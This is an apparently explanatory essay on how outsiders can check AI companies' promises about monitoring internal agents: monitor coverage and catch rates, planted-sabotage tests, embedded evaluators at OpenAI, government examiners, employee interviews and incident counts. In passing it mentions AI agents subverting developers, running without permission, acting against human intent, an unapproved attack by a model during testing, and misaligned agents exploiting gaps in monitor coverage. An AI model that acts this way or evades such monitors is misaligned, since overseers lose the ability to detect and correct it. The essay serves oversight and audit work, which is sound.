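*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outsiders test six claims about monitoring, the first of which is coverage. The second is that the monitors would detect a group of agents running without permission. The third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which needs testing because companies often build them from their own models. If the invented company's monitor covers 98% of sessions and recognises 80% of the sabotage it reads, it catches about 78% of sabotage overall. Improving the monitor's ability to recognise sabotage would help far more than covering the remaining 2% of sessions, but an auditor could discover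 this only by planting sabotage and measuring how much the monitor catches.

People also have to understand the transcripts they read, which is difficult when a session runs for many hours. The AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, pick out what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators can use such a tool only if the company has kept the transcript.

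### What companies could publish

The cheapest evidence is a set of figures that companies release regularly. IFP proposes five categories.

| Category | Examples | Use in checking a promise |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | Internal models' results on long, messy tasks; how much each stage of training contributes | Helps show whether a company is near a threshold |
| Capabilities for AI research | Tests of coding, generating ideas and directing projects | The same, for research automation |
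| Automation inside the company | Which tasks agents do, how often people review them, how the company divides its computing power | Shows whether human review is shrinking |
| Risk management and incidents | Frameworks, the steps taken to carry them out, failures | Identifies the measures to check |
| Model behaviour specifications | OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's constitution | Gives a standard for judging what an agent did |

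Outsiders would learn the most from the third category. If a company reported that people reviewed 30% of agents' training changes in one quarter and 10% in the next, readers could ask why before anything went wrong. But published figures cannot show whether the company counted correctly. They are also hard to compare because companies have not agreed on what counts as a review, a task or an incident.

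Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties use public sources to estimate research headcount and the division of computing power, without waiting for companies to publish the figures. They also suggest that third parties design surveys and time-tracking software that several companies could use, which would make the results easier to compare.

According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including models they never release. Information too sensitive for the public could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR concedes that these disclosures could discourage companies from looking for risks, since a company that finds none has none to disclose. One remedy is to make companies report the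 tests they ran as well as the findings, so that readers can distinguish a quarter in which 400 tests found no faults from one in which no tests were run.

The most open option is "total research transparency", which the AI Futures Project wants as part of a deal between the United States and China. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this roughly as letting everyone see anything that any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. This would make most promises easy to check, but it would also give every developer every improvement in training. That is tolerable only if the deal can stop developers from using those improvements to speed up AI development.

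### Auditors inside the company

Testing a finished model cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor with private access can also find errors that readers of a published report cannot see. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

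In September, Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

Apollo has the broadest task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend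 six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's help is no less useful for that, but it is a weak substitute for an audit.

The assessors have far less access than an employee does. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors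 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having one person's mistake published as fact, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent a definite answer to its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

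Transluce also agreed not to publish results about any internal-only model, although its staff will have access to at least one, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is a serious loss for oversight of research automation, because the models outsiders know least about may be the ones building their successors. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will see it.

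The best feature of these agreements is that auditors can disclose the limits of their work. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If an auditor asked for a random sample of sessions and the company instead provided sessions it had chosen itself, readers would know not to put much weight on a finding of no problems.

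These are early experiments, and neither Apollo nor Transluce is due to finish before 2027. A common standard has begun to form around AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work. METR also planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, which is a better way to check promises about monitoring and security than testing one model at a time.

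### Government staff inside companies

An official with legal powers could stay inside an AI company without its permission, unlike a private auditor, who has to leave if the company withdraws its invitation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the US government does at large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. Agencies would first publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level, so that the examiners had specific requirements to check.

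IFP would give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and has recommended a staff of 184. Some of the staff would work inside the companies and follow major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. In March 2025, METR asked the government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. CAISI staff inside the companies would be well placed to do this.

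Officials could use the same definitions to compare several companies and see secrets that competitors must not share with each other. They could do little to reassure the public if their reports stayed confidential, and their independence would depend on the government in power. IFP's plan also creates a conflict of interest, because CAISI would also contract with companies to support their safety work, including better monitoring, and might then have to inspect systems it had helped pay for. Separate teams could do the two jobs.

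In the United States, all of this is still a proposal. Britain is somewhat further along, since AISI already tests some companies' internal monitors, but it does so by agreement with the companies.

### Employees and incident records

Employees know what usually happens at a company, which may differ from the procedures in its documents. Von Arx said that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer might mention, for instance, that everyone approves agents' code late on a Friday without reading it.

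Choosing interviewees at random helps here too. If one engineer in ten knows about the Friday approvals, an auditor who interviews 22 engineers has a 90% chance of reaching at least one who knows. If only half of those who know would admit it, the auditor needs 45 interviews for the same chance of reaching someone who will. Neither calculation holds if the company chooses who may talk. Even good interviews are a poor way to measure how often something happens, so the auditor should follow them with a search of the code history.

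Whistleblowers can supply evidence that a company is deliberately hiding, which an auditor working from approved records would probably miss. But outsiders can't count on someone coming forward when a check is needed, and a lack of reports is weak evidence that measures are in place when employees could lose their jobs for speaking up. The legal protections also exclude many employees.

Incident records are the most direct evidence that a safeguard failed. In July 2026, METR listed the questions an outside investigation should answer after agents act against human intent, and described what access investigators might need and how to share the findings. METR then investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra, who works at METR, says the team published its methods and much of its evidence, though not the prompts it gave to its AI tools. She says a careful reader can interpret the incident about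 as well as she can. AISI has published a similar examination of why Mythos 5 carried out an unapproved attack during its test.

Incident counts are much harder to use. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year. One has good monitors and records nine, while the other records two and looks safer. If the first company catches 90% of deliberately planted faults and the second catches only 20%, dividing each company's count by its catch rate gives ten for both (9 ÷ 0.9 and 2 ÷ 0.2). But planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, in which case this method would underestimate the number of incidents.

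### Checking how a company uses its chips

Chip use can help outsiders check whether a company has halted a training run, because hiding the chips is harder than renaming the run. Suppose a company promises to halt a run that uses 60% of its chips. If chip use falls by only 5%, the company has either continued the run or moved most of those chips to other work. Electricity use and job records could help an inspector tell which.

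Hardware records are much less informative about what agents are working on. An agent designing the next model and an agent helping a customer with a spreadsheet can use a chip in very similar ways. Hardware checks would therefore work much better for verifying a promise to halt a large training run than for verifying the 14-day wait, where an inspector needs to know what the work is for.

This route is the least mature. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry set up a consortium to build prototypes, create shared hardware for testing them and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also recommends prizes, public research programmes and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor another country's computing power without its cooperation.

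Much of this technology may be unnecessary within one country. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible through the threat of legal action, because a court can demand records and punish people who falsify them. Rival governments cannot rely on each other's courts, so an agreement between the United States and China to slow automated research would need the technology far more than Anthropic's promise to wait two weeks would.

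### Secrecy, security, cost and independence

Companies most often object that the evidence contains trade secrets, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment. IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in how a company automates its research outweighs the commercial concern. IFP makes an exception for new breakthroughs.

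IFP's argument is more convincing for safeguards than for training. A rival gains almost nothing useful from knowing that a monitor covers 98% of sessions. Cotra adds that companies often learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Too much secrecy therefore slows the spread of good safeguards.

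Some redaction is still unavoidable, but METR's practice shows how to limit the damage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the draft report both with and without redactions, so they could see what the public would not. In its report on four companies' internal agents, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals nothing confidential, and its absence from a future report would be a warning sign.

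Security is a better reason for caution, because every auditor with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The usual solution is to keep the evidence on the company's premises. OpenAI will give Transluce devices and workspace there, and an auditor checking monitoring records doesn't need to copy model weights. Companies should also be careful about publishing which clusters have the weakest coverage, since thieves and misaligned agents could use the information. They could publish the overall coverage figure and give the breakdown only to the auditor.

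Outside checks cost little by the industry's standards. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI is less than 1% of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing in one quarter. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Skilled people are scarcer than money, and planting realistic sabotage takes far more of their time than checking 149 sessions.

Independence is the hardest of the four problems. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

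In its defence, METR discloses these ties and has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence behind each conclusion so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, but the redactions limit how well this can work. Adding evaluators would do little for independence if the same company can end all their contracts.

Gyges is right that METR cannot act like a bank supervisor, because it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. But METR can still tell the public that a claim is wrong, which is useful even without the power to stop a training run. Companies could make that role more secure without waiting for a law by letting someone other than their managers choose the auditor and by promising not to withdraw access before the auditor has published.
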